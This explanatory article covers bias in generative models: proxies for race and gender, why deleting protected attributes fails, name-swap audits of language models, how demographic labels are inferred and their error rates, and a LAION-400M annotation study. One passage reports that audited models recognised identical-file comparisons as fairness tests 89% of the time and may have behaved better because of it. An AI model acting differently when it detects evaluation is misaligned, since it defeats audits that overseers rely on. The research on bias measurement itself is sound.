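# Using protected attributes in training data to find and reduce bias in generative models

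## What are protected attributes, and why does deleting them leave bias behind?

Generative models are computer programs that produce text or images on request. During training, the program processes a very large collection of human-made examples, many of them from the web, and adjusts itself until its output resembles them. The output also reproduces social patterns in the examples, so if they mostly show engineers as men, the model will too. The obvious remedy of removing race, gender and similar traits from the training data tends to fail, for reasons computer scientists had worked out by 2011. Many of the methods researchers now use against bias instead collect information about race or gender and use it to reduce bias.

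### How a model takes over the proportions of its data

A language model, such as the GPT-4 model used in earlier versions of ChatGPT, writes one word or piece of a word at a time. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then computes a loss, a number that grows as the probability the model gave to the actual next word shrinks. It slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to lower the loss, and repeats this process over an enormous amount of text.

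Suppose 100 passages in the data contain the words "the nurse said that", and the next word is "she" in 80 of them and "he" in 20. If the model gives probability *p* to "she" and 1 − *p* to "he", its average loss is

−0.8 log *p* − 0.2 log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest at *p* = 0.8. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequency in the data, whether that frequency reflects the nursing workforce, the habits of novelists or an accident of which websites the developers collected. The loss treats a regularity of grammar and a regularity of prejudice in exactly the same way.

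Image generators usually learn from pictures with captions. In the most common design, developers add random noise to a picture and train the model to remove the noise, using the caption as a guide. The trained model can then turn pure noise and a caption into a new picture. If most training pictures captioned "nurse" show women, most of the pictures the model generates from that caption will also show women.

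The output can also be more skewed than the data. If 80% of the pronouns for nurses in the training data are "she", a chatbot set to always choose the most probable word would write "she" for every nurse. Researchers call this bias amplification.

### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a trait on which the law commonly forbids discrimination. The list varies by country and statute. A committee of the California State Assembly defines algorithmic discrimination as unjustified different treatment or impact that disfavours people because of race, colour, ethnicity or sex, among other traits. The committee counts pregnancy and childbirth under sex. Brookings' *Examining advanced AI capabilities and risks* gives gender, race and religion as examples.

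Lists of protected attributes rarely include location or income. A bank can usually lawfully refuse a loan because the applicant earns too little. Location and income matter here because they reveal protected attributes. In a segregated city, a person's address is good evidence of their race, and their salary is weaker evidence. A feature that someone can use to guess a protected attribute is called a proxy. Names, schools, dialects and lists of friends can also be proxies.

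The best-known example is redlining by American banks, in which a lender refuses or restricts services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or are people of colour. The lender can do this without asking any applicant's race. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) discusses a more recent case, taken from a newspaper investigation. An advertising network sorted website visitors into 66 groups using their browsing history, location and shopping. One group, "White Picket Fences", held people aged 25 to 44 with children and a median household income just above $50,000. Capital One used the groups to decide which credit card to show each visitor. Even without a field for race, such a system could steer minority customers towards worse credit, which is illegal in the United States.

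### What the bias looks like

Representation bias means that groups appear in the data or the output in unequal or distorted proportions. For example, an image generator asked for 100 portraits of "a person" might make 90 of them light-skinned, even though only 60% of people in its users' country are. For text, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, collected 500,000 short stories from five language models of 2023. Their prompts mentioned no race or gender. A typical one requested a story of up to 100 words about an American student who excels in science class. The stories often left out minority characters. Half the prompts included a stronger and a weaker character, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one, and minority characters appeared far more often as the weaker one.

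A model has association bias when it links a group to a concept, such as an occupation or a crime, more often than the group's overall share would predict. Suppose women make up half of all the people an image generator draws, but 90% of the nurses and 10% of the engineers. The generator has no representation bias by gender but strong association bias, which counting only the total number of women would miss.

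In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four models write profiles of fictional people. In some prompts, the only indication of the person's ethnicity was a name. Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the person upper-class in 38% of profiles with white-associated names and 14% of those with Black-associated names. It made the person lower-class in 4% and 12%, respectively. These percentages are rough because there were only 50 profiles per ethnic group. Some difference of this kind also exists in American society, so Wang and colleagues compare the models' output with real population figures as well as between groups. The output differs from the population figures in odd ways. For example, the models made the person Jewish in between 72% and 82% of profiles with white-associated names.

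Both sorts of bias are usually latent, meaning invisible until someone compares outputs or data group by group. A single story about a white science student is unremarkable, as is a single upper-class character with a white-sounding name.

### How the attribute gets into the training data

A bank can delete an attribute from its table of past loans by removing a column, but training data for a generative model rarely has such a column.

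Protected attributes are often part of what the training data describes. A caption might read "a woman repairing a bicycle", or an obituary might mention that its subject was the first Black judge in the county. Deleting every such word would remove relevant information from the caption and the obituary, and the bicycle picture would still show a woman.

The attribute can also be a label that an annotator or a classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) adds to an example, such as a note that the person in a photograph appears to be female. Labels are easy to delete because they are separate from the example, but deleting them leaves the example unchanged. Most web data has no such labels to begin with.

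The third source is any detail from which a reader or a model could infer the attribute without anyone stating it. If a story describes a woman named Lakisha who grew up on the South Side of Chicago, most readers in the United States would guess her race even though the story contains no racial term. A model trained on millions of pages about Chicago could make the same connection. Developers can't delete these details without deleting names, places and much of ordinary prose.

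### The argument against deletion

The idea that a system is fair if it never sees the protected attribute is now called "fairness through unawareness". Dwork and colleagues called it "fairness through blindness", and listed the attack that defeats it in an appendix of practices they wanted to prevent. The attack relies on what they called redundant encoding, which means that other data also contain the attribute. They argued that months or years of online activity can reveal a person's group membership even when no single entry does. In their Facebook example, deleting the fields for a user's sex and the sex they are interested in almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, because an earlier, informal study had found that the stated preferences of a man's male friends were enough to predict his own. They added that a redundant encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody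 intends or notices it.

A small example shows how much bias remains after a developer deletes a protected attribute. It has two groups, A and B, of 100 people each. In the past, 70% of group A and 40% of group B were approved for a loan, and approval depended only on group. The developer deletes the group column and trains a model on the one remaining feature, whether a person lives in the north or the south. The two groups mostly live in different regions.

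| | People from A | People from B | Past approvals | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90 | 10 | 63 + 4 = 67 | 67% |
| South | 10 | 90 | 7 + 36 = 43 | 43% |

The model now treats everyone in the north alike, but 90% of group A lives there, so the average prediction for group A is 0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × 43 = 64.6%. For group B it is 0.1 × 67 + 0.9 × 43 = 45.4%. Deletion has reduced the gap from 30 points to 19.2, so about two thirds of the original discrimination remains even though the model was trained without the group attribute.

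How much of the gap remains depends on how well the proxy separates the groups. When the groups are equal in size and their shares mirror each other, as they do here, the remaining gap is the original gap times the square of the difference in shares, or 30 × (0.9 − 0.1)² = 19.2 points. If the split were 75% and 25%, only 7.5 points would remain, and if both groups were spread evenly, the gap would vanish. So deletion can work when nothing else in the data tracks the group. Extra proxies restore more of the gap. If the data also included a type of first name that 90% of group A and 10% of group B have, with no further connection to location inside either group, the gap would rise to 23.4 points. A generative model trains on text with many such features, each of them weak, and their effects add up.

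In this toy example, the developer could delete location as well, and the model would predict 55% for everybody. In real data, though, a postcode or a name usually carries other information that the model needs, and if the postcode is deleted, the person's school or employer can still indicate their group. Calculating the figures 64.6% and 45.4% also required knowing who belongs to which group. A developer who has deleted the group column can see that the model treats north and south differently, but can't tell whom this hurts. The law review article *Race-Aware Algorithms* describes a consensus that blinding a model does not prevent discriminatory effects, and adds that discarding demographic data makes bias harder to detect and can sometimes make it worse.

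Deleting a protected attribute could also make bias worse. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) uses predictions for college admissions to argue that blinding an algorithm to race is misleading and may do harm. Suppose students from one group have had less coaching for an entrance test, so that a score of 600 from one of them signals more ability than a 600 from a student outside the group. A model trained with group membership can learn this difference, but a blind model has to treat every 600 the same way, so it will underrate the students who had less coaching. In their admissions data, Kleinberg and colleagues found that including variables such as race could raise both equity and efficiency, which are usually assumed to trade off against each other.

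Both papers consider blindness a mistake, but they disagree about what should replace it. Dwork and colleagues build fairness into the decision rule by requiring that similar people receive similar treatment. They write this as *D*(*Mx*, *My*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*), which means that for any two people *x* and *y*, the difference between the chances the system gives them must be no larger than the distance between them for the task at hand. Someone has to define that distance, and comparing people from different groups may take human judgement about what those groups' records mean, hence the "awareness" in the title. They concede that justifying such a measure is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. Kleinberg and colleagues would include race to make the prediction as accurate as possible, then address equity afterwards, for example by setting different admission thresholds for different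 groups.

Both papers concern systems that classify people. The argument against deleting protected attributes also applies to generative models, since text and images contain even more proxies for those attributes than a loan file does. The remedies transfer less well, because a model that writes a story about a scientist has no admission threshold to adjust, and there is no agreed measure of how far apart two stories should be.

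*Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a 2023 UK government discussion paper on the most advanced general-purpose models, states that removing attributes like race and gender from training data has "generally proven ineffective" against algorithmic bias, because models can infer them from names, locations and other factors that seem unrelated. This is a fair summary of the argument in earlier research, but it presents no new test, and the word "proven" raises the question of whether models really do use such clues.

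### Names as a test

The direct way to find out is to change only the clue. Economists have long tested employers this way by sending them identical résumés under different names. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) applied the method to language models. They chose 40 first names that Americans in an earlier survey had most consistently perceived as Black or white and as male or female, then added a typical surname for each racial group, Washington for the Black names and Becker for the white ones. They put each name into 42 prompts that didn't mention race or gender and called for a number, such as a first offer for a used bicycle, a starting salary or a candidate's chance of winning an election. They ran every combination 100 times, which gave 168,000 answers from GPT-4.

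When GPT-4 was told only that the user wanted to buy a bicycle from the named person, it suggested offers averaging $74 for sellers with Black-associated names and $154 for sellers with white-associated names. The average was $61 for names associated with Black women and $226 for names associated with white men. The prompts came in three versions with increasing detail, and the offers depended heavily on how much detail the prompt gave.

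| Item for sale | Information in the prompt | Average offer, Black-associated names | Average offer, white-associated names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | None | $74 | $154 |
| Bicycle | Make, model and year | $338 | $342 |
| Bicycle | The same, plus an estimated value | $394 | $394 |
| Car | None | $16,410 | $18,718 |
| Car | Make, model and year | $8,175 | $8,199 |
| Car | The same, plus an estimated value | $12,315 | $12,461 |
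| House | None | $351,640 | $348,488 |
| House | Size, location and description | $275,710 | $302,528 |
| House | The same, plus an estimated value | $449,412 | $449,675 |

The bicycle and car results fit a simple explanation, that the model relies on a stereotype about the seller's wealth when the prompt gives no details about the goods. The house result doesn't fit, because adding a description created a racial gap of almost $27,000 that had not been there before. Some of GPT-4's answers explicitly included the assumption that the white seller lived in a neighbourhood with a higher price per square foot. In these answers, GPT-4 had inferred race from the name, neighbourhood from race, and price from neighbourhood, although the prompt described the same house in Austin, Texas, for every seller and gave nothing about the seller except a name.

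Adding an estimated value to the prompt removed most of the differences, though not all. For a city council race, GPT-4 put the chances of candidates with Black-associated and white-associated names at 43% when the prompt gave no background on them. When the prompt included a biography and the amount the candidate had raised, the estimates were 45% for Black-associated names and 52% for white-associated ones. In the basketball scenario, the model instead favoured Black-associated names, as Salinas and colleagues had expected. Five other models, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, gave broadly similar results. Salinas and colleagues concluded that masking race and gender may not be enough to prevent disparities.

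Their study measures the effect of names, which can signal more than race. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on decisions about people, warns that the racial signal varies from name to name and is mixed up with social class. Some of the $80 difference between the two bicycle offers may therefore be a penalty for seeming poor. This makes little difference to the seller, but it is another reason to study income alongside race.

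The models in that audit are now old, and newer ones often do better. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models judged job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference after the standard correction for making many comparisons, some of which will look significant by luck. Files with Black-associated names were rated slightly more favourably, by 0.047 points on a five-point scale. In the rankings, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic difference they measured.

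In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) reached a similar result in medicine. They gave written cases of patients in pain to 17 models in 24 configurations, with race and sex either stated or signalled by a name, and none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction. The models' pain ratings were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than one point in ten. The evidence on opioid prescriptions was weaker, because the first of the two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

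Neither study repeats the bicycle question. Both supplied a detailed file about each person, and Salinas and colleagues had already found that detail often shrinks the gap. The models may also have behaved better because they recognised a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them side-by-side files that were identical except for the name and asked an open question about the purpose, the models described the exercise as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Disguised versions, which the models seldom identified as tests, also produced no detectable penalty, although their rankings in lending and medicine were too imprecise to rule out a small one.

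Tests that give the model less information still find an effect. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models that run on a user's own hardware fill a gap in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 answers, the models leaned towards names that were white, popular, older and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest influence and race the smallest, and the result depended heavily on the sentence. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten ways of measuring bias across ten leading models. The measures detect bias but differ on which models are most biased. Two tests that force the model to choose give opposite results on age, with one showing a lean towards the younger job candidate and the other a lean against the stereotype.

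In 2026, proxies still seem able to change a model's output, especially when the model has little other information, but in well-documented decisions the effect of a name on current models seems often too small to detect. However, a name is only one proxy, and probably the one developers have worked on most. Young and Matthews cite earlier work in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. They also cite a résumé study that comes closer to testing deletion than any name audit. Researchers removed the identifying details from the résumés, but across nine models the remaining prose still revealed the applicants' demographic identity.

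## Where do the attribute labels come from, and how far can they be trusted?

Most web data has no labels for race or gender, so researchers have to obtain them. The people in the data can report their own, or an annotator or a program can guess them from a face, pronoun, name or address. A guess records a perceived attribute, which may differ from what the person would report.

Generated faces and fictional characters have no self-identification to check a label against. Shieh and colleagues therefore measure only the observed identity of the characters in their model-written stories, although they treat self-identification as the gold standard for real people.

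### Asking people

The largest recent effort to collect self-reported labels for photographs is Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). The participants came from 81 countries or regions, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*.

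Sony hired four data vendors, which recruited participants and paid them at least their local minimum wage. Participants signed a consent form, submitted photographs of themselves and reported their age, pronouns, ancestry, nationality and skin tone. They could answer "prefer not to say" about their pronouns. They could also report a disability or pregnancy, which Sony publishes only as totals. Annotators added visible details such as head position. If a participant withdraws consent, Sony deletes their data, releases a new version of the dataset and tells every user to delete the old one. This doesn't change software that someone has already built with the data.

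The photographs cost about $308,500. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000. The total was roughly $74 per photograph, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. The photographs alone cost about $30 each, and at that price 400 million would cost $12 billion. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used automatic labels for a web collection of that size.

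FHIBE also leaves out some groups and underrepresents others. Participants had to pass a short English test, and Sony excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions and four American states, including California and Texas. Sony aimed for an even spread across 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but younger people and people of African or Asian ancestry are overrepresented, while older people and people with lighter skin are underrepresented.

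Developers may use FHIBE only for evaluation and for building methods that detect or reduce bias. The terms forbid predicting a participant's race or gender from the images. This protects the participants, but it also seems to rule out a valuable check of how often a race or gender classifier agrees with how participants describe themselves.

Self-reports can also change. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, cite research showing that 6.1% of the US population changed their reported race and ethnicity between the 2000 and 2010 censuses. They add that people may give a mortgage lender and the census different answers.

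### Asking annotators

The labels in most face datasets record what viewers perceived. In CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity photographs, third parties decided whether to label each face "Male" (*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, 2026). FairFace sorts faces by appearance into seven racial groups and two genders. Such labels need no cooperation from the person pictured, so they are far cheaper than FHIBE's, and developers can train a classifier on them and run it on millions of new images. But nobody can tell from a photograph which pronouns a person uses or where their grandparents came from.

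Annotators mostly agree about gender. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had two people label 6,000 generated images. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. However, the annotators couldn't assign a gender to 12.48% of the images, which showed several people, nobody or only someone's back.

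Race is harder to label. In *EquiSteer* (2026), two annotators labelled generated portraits and disagreed with each other about race roughly as often as either disagreed with GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. A classifier's measured accuracy on race therefore depends partly on whose labels the researcher chose.

### Reading words and pronouns

Text often states gender through pronouns, titles and words such as "mother". Shieh and colleagues used a language model to identify which of these words referred to which character, then matched them against lists of feminine, masculine and non-binary terms. They marked a character "unspecified" when nothing matched and "unsure" when terms from several lists matched. After training on 150 hand-labelled examples, the model found 97.0% of the gender references present, and 98.0% of those it extracted were correct.

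Word lists work poorly for first-person writing, which may contain no gendered word about the narrator. They also miss newly coined pronouns and can't be used to tell that a woman is transgender if the text only calls her "she". Researchers have also used word lists to label photographs as male or female from their captions, which brings the caption writer's assumptions into the label.

### Estimating race and income from names and places

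Names are the usual source of race labels in text. The US census publishes the racial breakdown of 162,253 surnames. Among Americans with the surname Lee, 43.8% are Asian, 37.3% white, 16.9% Black and 2.0% Hispanic, so a program that labels every Lee as Asian will be wrong for more than half of them.

A common precaution is to label people only when their surname indicates one group with at least 90% probability. This rule labels people named Rodriguez, 94.1% of whom are Hispanic, and people named Washington, 91.6% of whom are Black, but not people named Lee. But Black and white Americans share many surnames, partly because slaveholders imposed their own names on the people they enslaved, so the rule leaves a large share of Black people unlabeled. Kozlowski and colleagues tried several versions of the rule on 1.6 million US authors of scientific papers, and every version severely undercounted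 Black authors.

They recommend fractional assignment instead. Each Lee counts as 0.438 of an Asian person, 0.373 of a white person and so on, and the researcher adds up the fractions. This avoids the threshold problem, but their comparison can't show that the totals are right, because the papers contained no self-reported race and the fractional count was itself the benchmark. The totals may well be inaccurate for scientists. Asian people make up 24.5% of the authors by this count but only 5.0% of the population in the census data, so a scientist called Lee is probably more likely to be Asian than the census table suggests.

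Shieh and colleagues adapted the method to first names, using Florida voter records in which 27.4 million people had reported their race. Those records have no Middle Eastern category, so for that group they used countries of origin from Wikipedia biographies. They found a match for 99.98% of the named characters in their stories. That figure measures coverage, not accuracy, because the method splits a name like Joy across several races regardless of what the story implies about the character.

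Regulators and companies often combine the surname with an address. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates the probability that a person with surname *s* living in area *g* belongs to racial group *r*:

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r′* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r′*)

Here P(*r* | *s*) is the group's share of people with that surname, P(*g* | *r*) is the share of the group that lives in the area, and the sum runs over all groups *r′*. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the country's Black residents live in a neighbourhood, but only 1 in 10,000 of every other group do. The Black share for Lee then gets ten times the weight of the others, and the probability that a Lee who lives there is Black rises from 16.9% to 67%.

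The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group, but this assumption fails when relatives live near one another. *STRATA* (2025) reports a 15.1% error rate for BISG among Florida voters and describes research showing that BISG often labels minority residents of affluent areas as white. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a version that also uses first names. In their sample of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, it labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters, almost a third, as white.

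*Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed check of labels inferred from names against self-reports, using a survey of 19,924 social science authors. The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, was wrong for only 4.6% of them, but error rates varied widely between groups. The tools misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men, Chinese women 43% of the time and non-binary people every time. The race tools mislabelled fewer than 10% of white authors but between 55% and 80% of Black, Filipino and Middle Eastern or North African authors. Results from one population also may not carry over to another. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (2026) concludes that accuracy figures from Western populations substantially understate the error on multicultural data.

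Researchers can also estimate income from an address. Xin and colleagues matched each voter's ZIP code to census-based figures for the area's median family income, poverty rate and unemployment. These figures describe the neighbourhood, so a surgeon and a cleaner in the same ZIP code get the same figures. The people who write web pages about a place may also be richer or poorer than their neighbours.

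### Using a classifier

Studies of image generators usually rely on a classifier to label attributes. Some classifiers, like the one trained on FairFace, learn from labelled faces. Others use CLIP, a model that measures how well a sentence fits a picture. To label gender, the researcher compares each image with "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" and uses the better match as the label.

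Lyu and colleagues compared seven such tools with their human labels. They scored each generator's bias from 0 (equal numbers of men and women on every prompt) to 1 (only one gender on each prompt). The table shows four of the seven tools and CLIP-Enhance, which they built. The last column gives the error in the bias score for Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, one of their three generators.

| Tool | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly | Usable images kept | Unusable images removed | Error in bias score |
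|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.5% | 90.2% | 100% | 0% | −4.9% |
| CLIP-Prob | 99.7% | 94.3% | 19.1% | 98.1% | +27.0% |
| Face++ | 98.1% | 77.1% | 97.9% | 71.2% | −5.9% |
| FairFace | 98.7% | 88.3% | 98.4% | 71.6% | −5.6% |
| CLIP-Enhance | 99.0% | 92.4% | 97.5% | 82.9% | −0.5% |

CLIP-Prob labelled individual images more accurately than any other tool but gave the worst estimate of bias. It accepts an image only when CLIP strongly favours one gender, so it discarded four fifths of the usable images, and the rest were not typical. Plain CLIP assigns a gender to every image, even one with nobody in it. CLIP-Enhance first removes images without one clear face and then applies CLIP.

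Estimates of how accurately classifiers label race vary with the test. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that the FairFace classifier was 95.7% accurate on race across 1,832 generated faces, counting a label as correct if it matched the race requested in the prompt. The test left out the Middle Eastern and Latino categories because the classifier confused them too often. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared three classifiers. All three agreed on 53–80% of the images that FairFace labelled white, Black or Asian, but on only 14–26% of those it labelled Indian or Latino. A reported change in the number of Latino faces may therefore be due more to the choice of classifier than to the generator.

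### What label errors do to a measurement

Suppose 20 of every 100 people an image generator draws are women, and a gender classifier is right 90% of the time for both women and men. It will label 18 of the 20 women and 8 of the 80 men as women. The measured share of women is then 26%, so the generator looks less biased than it is.

A researcher who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation. If *m* is the measured share, *t* the proportion of women whom the classifier labels as women and *f* the proportion of men whom it labels as women, the true share is

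*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

Here that gives (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20, the correct answer.

A classifier whose error rates differ between groups can also create the appearance of bias. At the error rates Lyu and colleagues found for FairFace, a generator that drew equal numbers of women and men would appear to draw 44.8% women.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, turned this correction into a procedure called CLEAM, which also calculates a confidence interval. To get the true proportions for testing it, they paid crowd workers to label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. They generated the Stable Diffusion images from four prompts that all began "A photo with the face of" and classified them with CLIP, which was 98.7% accurate on average.

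| End of the prompt | Women, human labels | Women, CLIP | Women, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| "one person" | 22.6% | 24.1% | 23.0% |
| "a human being" | 26.2% | 27.7% | 26.3% |
| "a person" | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

The correction makes more difference when the classifier is weaker. Women made up 64.2% of the faces generated by StyleGAN2, but the estimate from a classifier that recognised 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men was 53.2%, close to balance. Correcting it with CLEAM raised the estimate to 63.6%.

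Teo and colleagues argue that such errors cast doubt on earlier claims of progress. One debiasing method had reported a 2.35% improvement in fairness, while the smallest measurement error they found for the face generators was 4.98%. This criticism is somewhat too strong. If the same classifier measures a generator before and after a change, and its error rates stay constant, both measurements shift predictably. With their best classifier, the measured change would be 93% of the true one. Near balance, the measurements can still show an improvement when fairness has worsened. For example, a rise from 50% to 53% women would be measured as a rise from 48.2% to 51.0%.

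CLEAM handles only attributes with two values. It also needs the classifier's error rates on generated images, though Teo and colleagues found that rates measured on real photographs were a good approximation. The correction magnifies random error. Dividing by 0.80 widens the margin of error by a quarter, but a classifier that is right only 60% of the time for both groups would require dividing by 0.20, which makes the margin five times as wide. CLEAM corrects only the total, so it doesn't help a developer who needs correct labels on individual training images.

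Later work has found errors that this formula can't correct. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, images without a usable face belong to neither group, so a two-group formula can't account for them. The formula also can't correct label errors that are related to the outcome, as in the North Carolina study. Xin and colleagues linked the voters to average car insurance prices for their ZIP code, age and gender. By self-reported race, prices were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. Mislabelling alone would have shrunk the gap to $1.71 by mixing the two groups. But with race estimated from names and addresses, the gap was $3.42, probably because the method tends to assign people the predominant race of their neighbourhood, and insurance prices also depend on neighbourhood. Xin and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that proxies alone generally can't determine the exact size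 of a disparity, only a range.

Sometimes the bias is so large that label errors can't plausibly explain it. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) makes this argument about the excess of white faces it found in image generators' output. For the finding to be false, FairFace would have had to mislabel a large proportion of the non-white faces as white.

### The dispute over categories

Some critics would object to the labels even if they were more accurate. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that guessing gender from names misgenders transgender people and erases non-binary people, whom most tools exclude by design. They also say researchers often confuse a person's identity with how others perceive them. A name may be reasonable evidence of the gender an employer will assume an applicant to be, but poor evidence of the applicant's own gender.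 Researchers also can't know the error rate for a new population without asking its members, so Gautam and colleagues say readers shouldn't take results seriously without such a check.

The labels similarly fail to represent people with mixed identities. BISG divides everyone among six mutually exclusive groups. Kozlowski and colleagues removed the census categories for American Indians and for people of two or more races, because these made up only 0.69% and 1.76% of the authors in their data, and redistributed their share among the remaining four groups.

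Researchers usually reply that their claims are only about groups. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes a LinkedIn system limited to group estimates, and *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) explains the principle behind it. The system estimates the probability that a member belongs to each racial or ethnic group, uses these probabilities only to calculate totals, and never assigns anyone a race. Meta's advertising system does assign a user the most probable race once its probability reaches 50%, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025).

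The reply addresses the complaint that a company has labelled a person without asking, and it limits the privacy risk, but it doesn't address the complaint about miscounting. If a tool mislabels most Black authors, the total for Black authors will be wrong unless the errors cancel out. Lockhart and colleagues accept name-based estimates more readily for totals than for individuals, but advise researchers against making them when the purpose doesn't justify it.

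The group-level defence is stronger for generated images, because there is no person to misgender and researchers often want to know how viewers will perceive the picture. A researcher can defensibly report that 20% of the faces look like women to most annotators. But a classifier with only two gender labels can't label anyone non-binary, so it can't detect whether a generator leaves non-binary people out.

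## What do labelled images reveal about the bias an image generator learns?

The most detailed evidence about image generators' training data concerns LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Developers have used the LAION collections to train the Stable Diffusion image generators and many versions of CLIP. Earlier audits labelled small parts of these collections or searched only the captions, which often don't describe the people in the picture. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Leander Girrbach and colleagues labelled every person their software could find. They then counted how often each group appears with particular words and tested whether the counts predict what Stable Diffusion generates.

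### Labelling 200 million people

LAION publishes links rather than images, and some links stop working. The copy that Girrbach's team collected in September 2022 contains 376 million images, about nine tenths of the original. They ran YOLO11, an object detector that draws a box around each person it finds, and set it to accept doubtful cases because they preferred a few false boxes to missed people. One annotator checked 200 images and found that the boxes were correct in 82.5%, while 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person and 7.5% had a person without a box.

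The team then discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

To label gender, the researchers had three models that can interpret images each classify a sample of 3 million boxes as "male", "female", "mixed" (containing both men and women) or "unclear". They then selected 25,000 boxes per label. All three models gave the same label to each selected box, except for about a quarter of the "mixed" boxes, where only two did. The researchers trained a single classifier on most of these 100,000 boxes, then ran it on all 199.9 million.

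To label race, the researchers defined seven groups and searched the captions for related terms, including country names such as "Iraq" and "Japan". For each group they took a million boxes from the matching images, and kept a box only if all three models chose the group that the caption suggested. A third of the boxes for the Black group passed this test, but only 2.7% of those for the Latino group did. They then trained the race classifier on up to 25,000 boxes per group and a similar number labelled "unclear".

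The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of the boxes held back from training, and the race classifier on 87.3%. These figures are inflated because the team had already removed the boxes on which the models disagreed. The gender classifier scored 95% and 90% on two outside datasets with human labels. The race classifier may also have relied on cues other than faces. All its Middle Eastern examples came from images whose captions contained a related country or ethnic term, and these images could share clothing and settings as well as facial features. The team noticed that the gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden.

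Two people also labelled 648 of the images by hand. The team compared the labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For race, kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and a human, and was 0.654 between the two humans. If annotators used the seven groups and "unclear" equally often, they would agree on one image in eight by chance. These kappas would then mean that the two humans agreed on about 70% of the images, and that the classifier agreed with a human on about 68% on average. The classifier therefore agrees with a person almost as often as another person does, but people often disagree. Most of the disagreement concerned White, Latino and Middle Eastern people, or East Asian and Southeast Asian people. For gender, the classifier and the humans never confused men with women, but they differed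 over which boxes were "unclear" or "mixed".

### Who appears, and with which words

The classifier labelled 42% of the detected people as men and 35% as women. The rest were mixed or unclear. Only 17% of the images show both men and women, which makes it easier for a model to link a caption to one gender.

About 28% of the boxes show people perceived as White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. More than half the boxes have no clear race label, so White people make up over half of the boxes with a clear label. The true proportion is probably higher, because the classifier mislabelled White people as "unclear" more often than others. The team found similar proportions in CC12M, another web collection.

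The images are also unevenly spread across countries. Captions mention China more often than any other country, but fewer than a quarter of those images show a person. Among images with people, the United States comes first with 603,000, followed by India with 602,000, although India has about four times the population.

To look for harmful associations, Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "burglar", "fraud" and "suspect". They left out images with unclear or mixed labels, then compared each group's share of the crime-word images with its share of the whole collection:

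relative change = (share with crime words − overall share) / overall share

For example, if a group makes up 4% of the whole collection and 6% of the crime-word images, its relative change is (6 − 4) / 4, or +50%.

| Perceived group | Relative change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
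| White | −22% |
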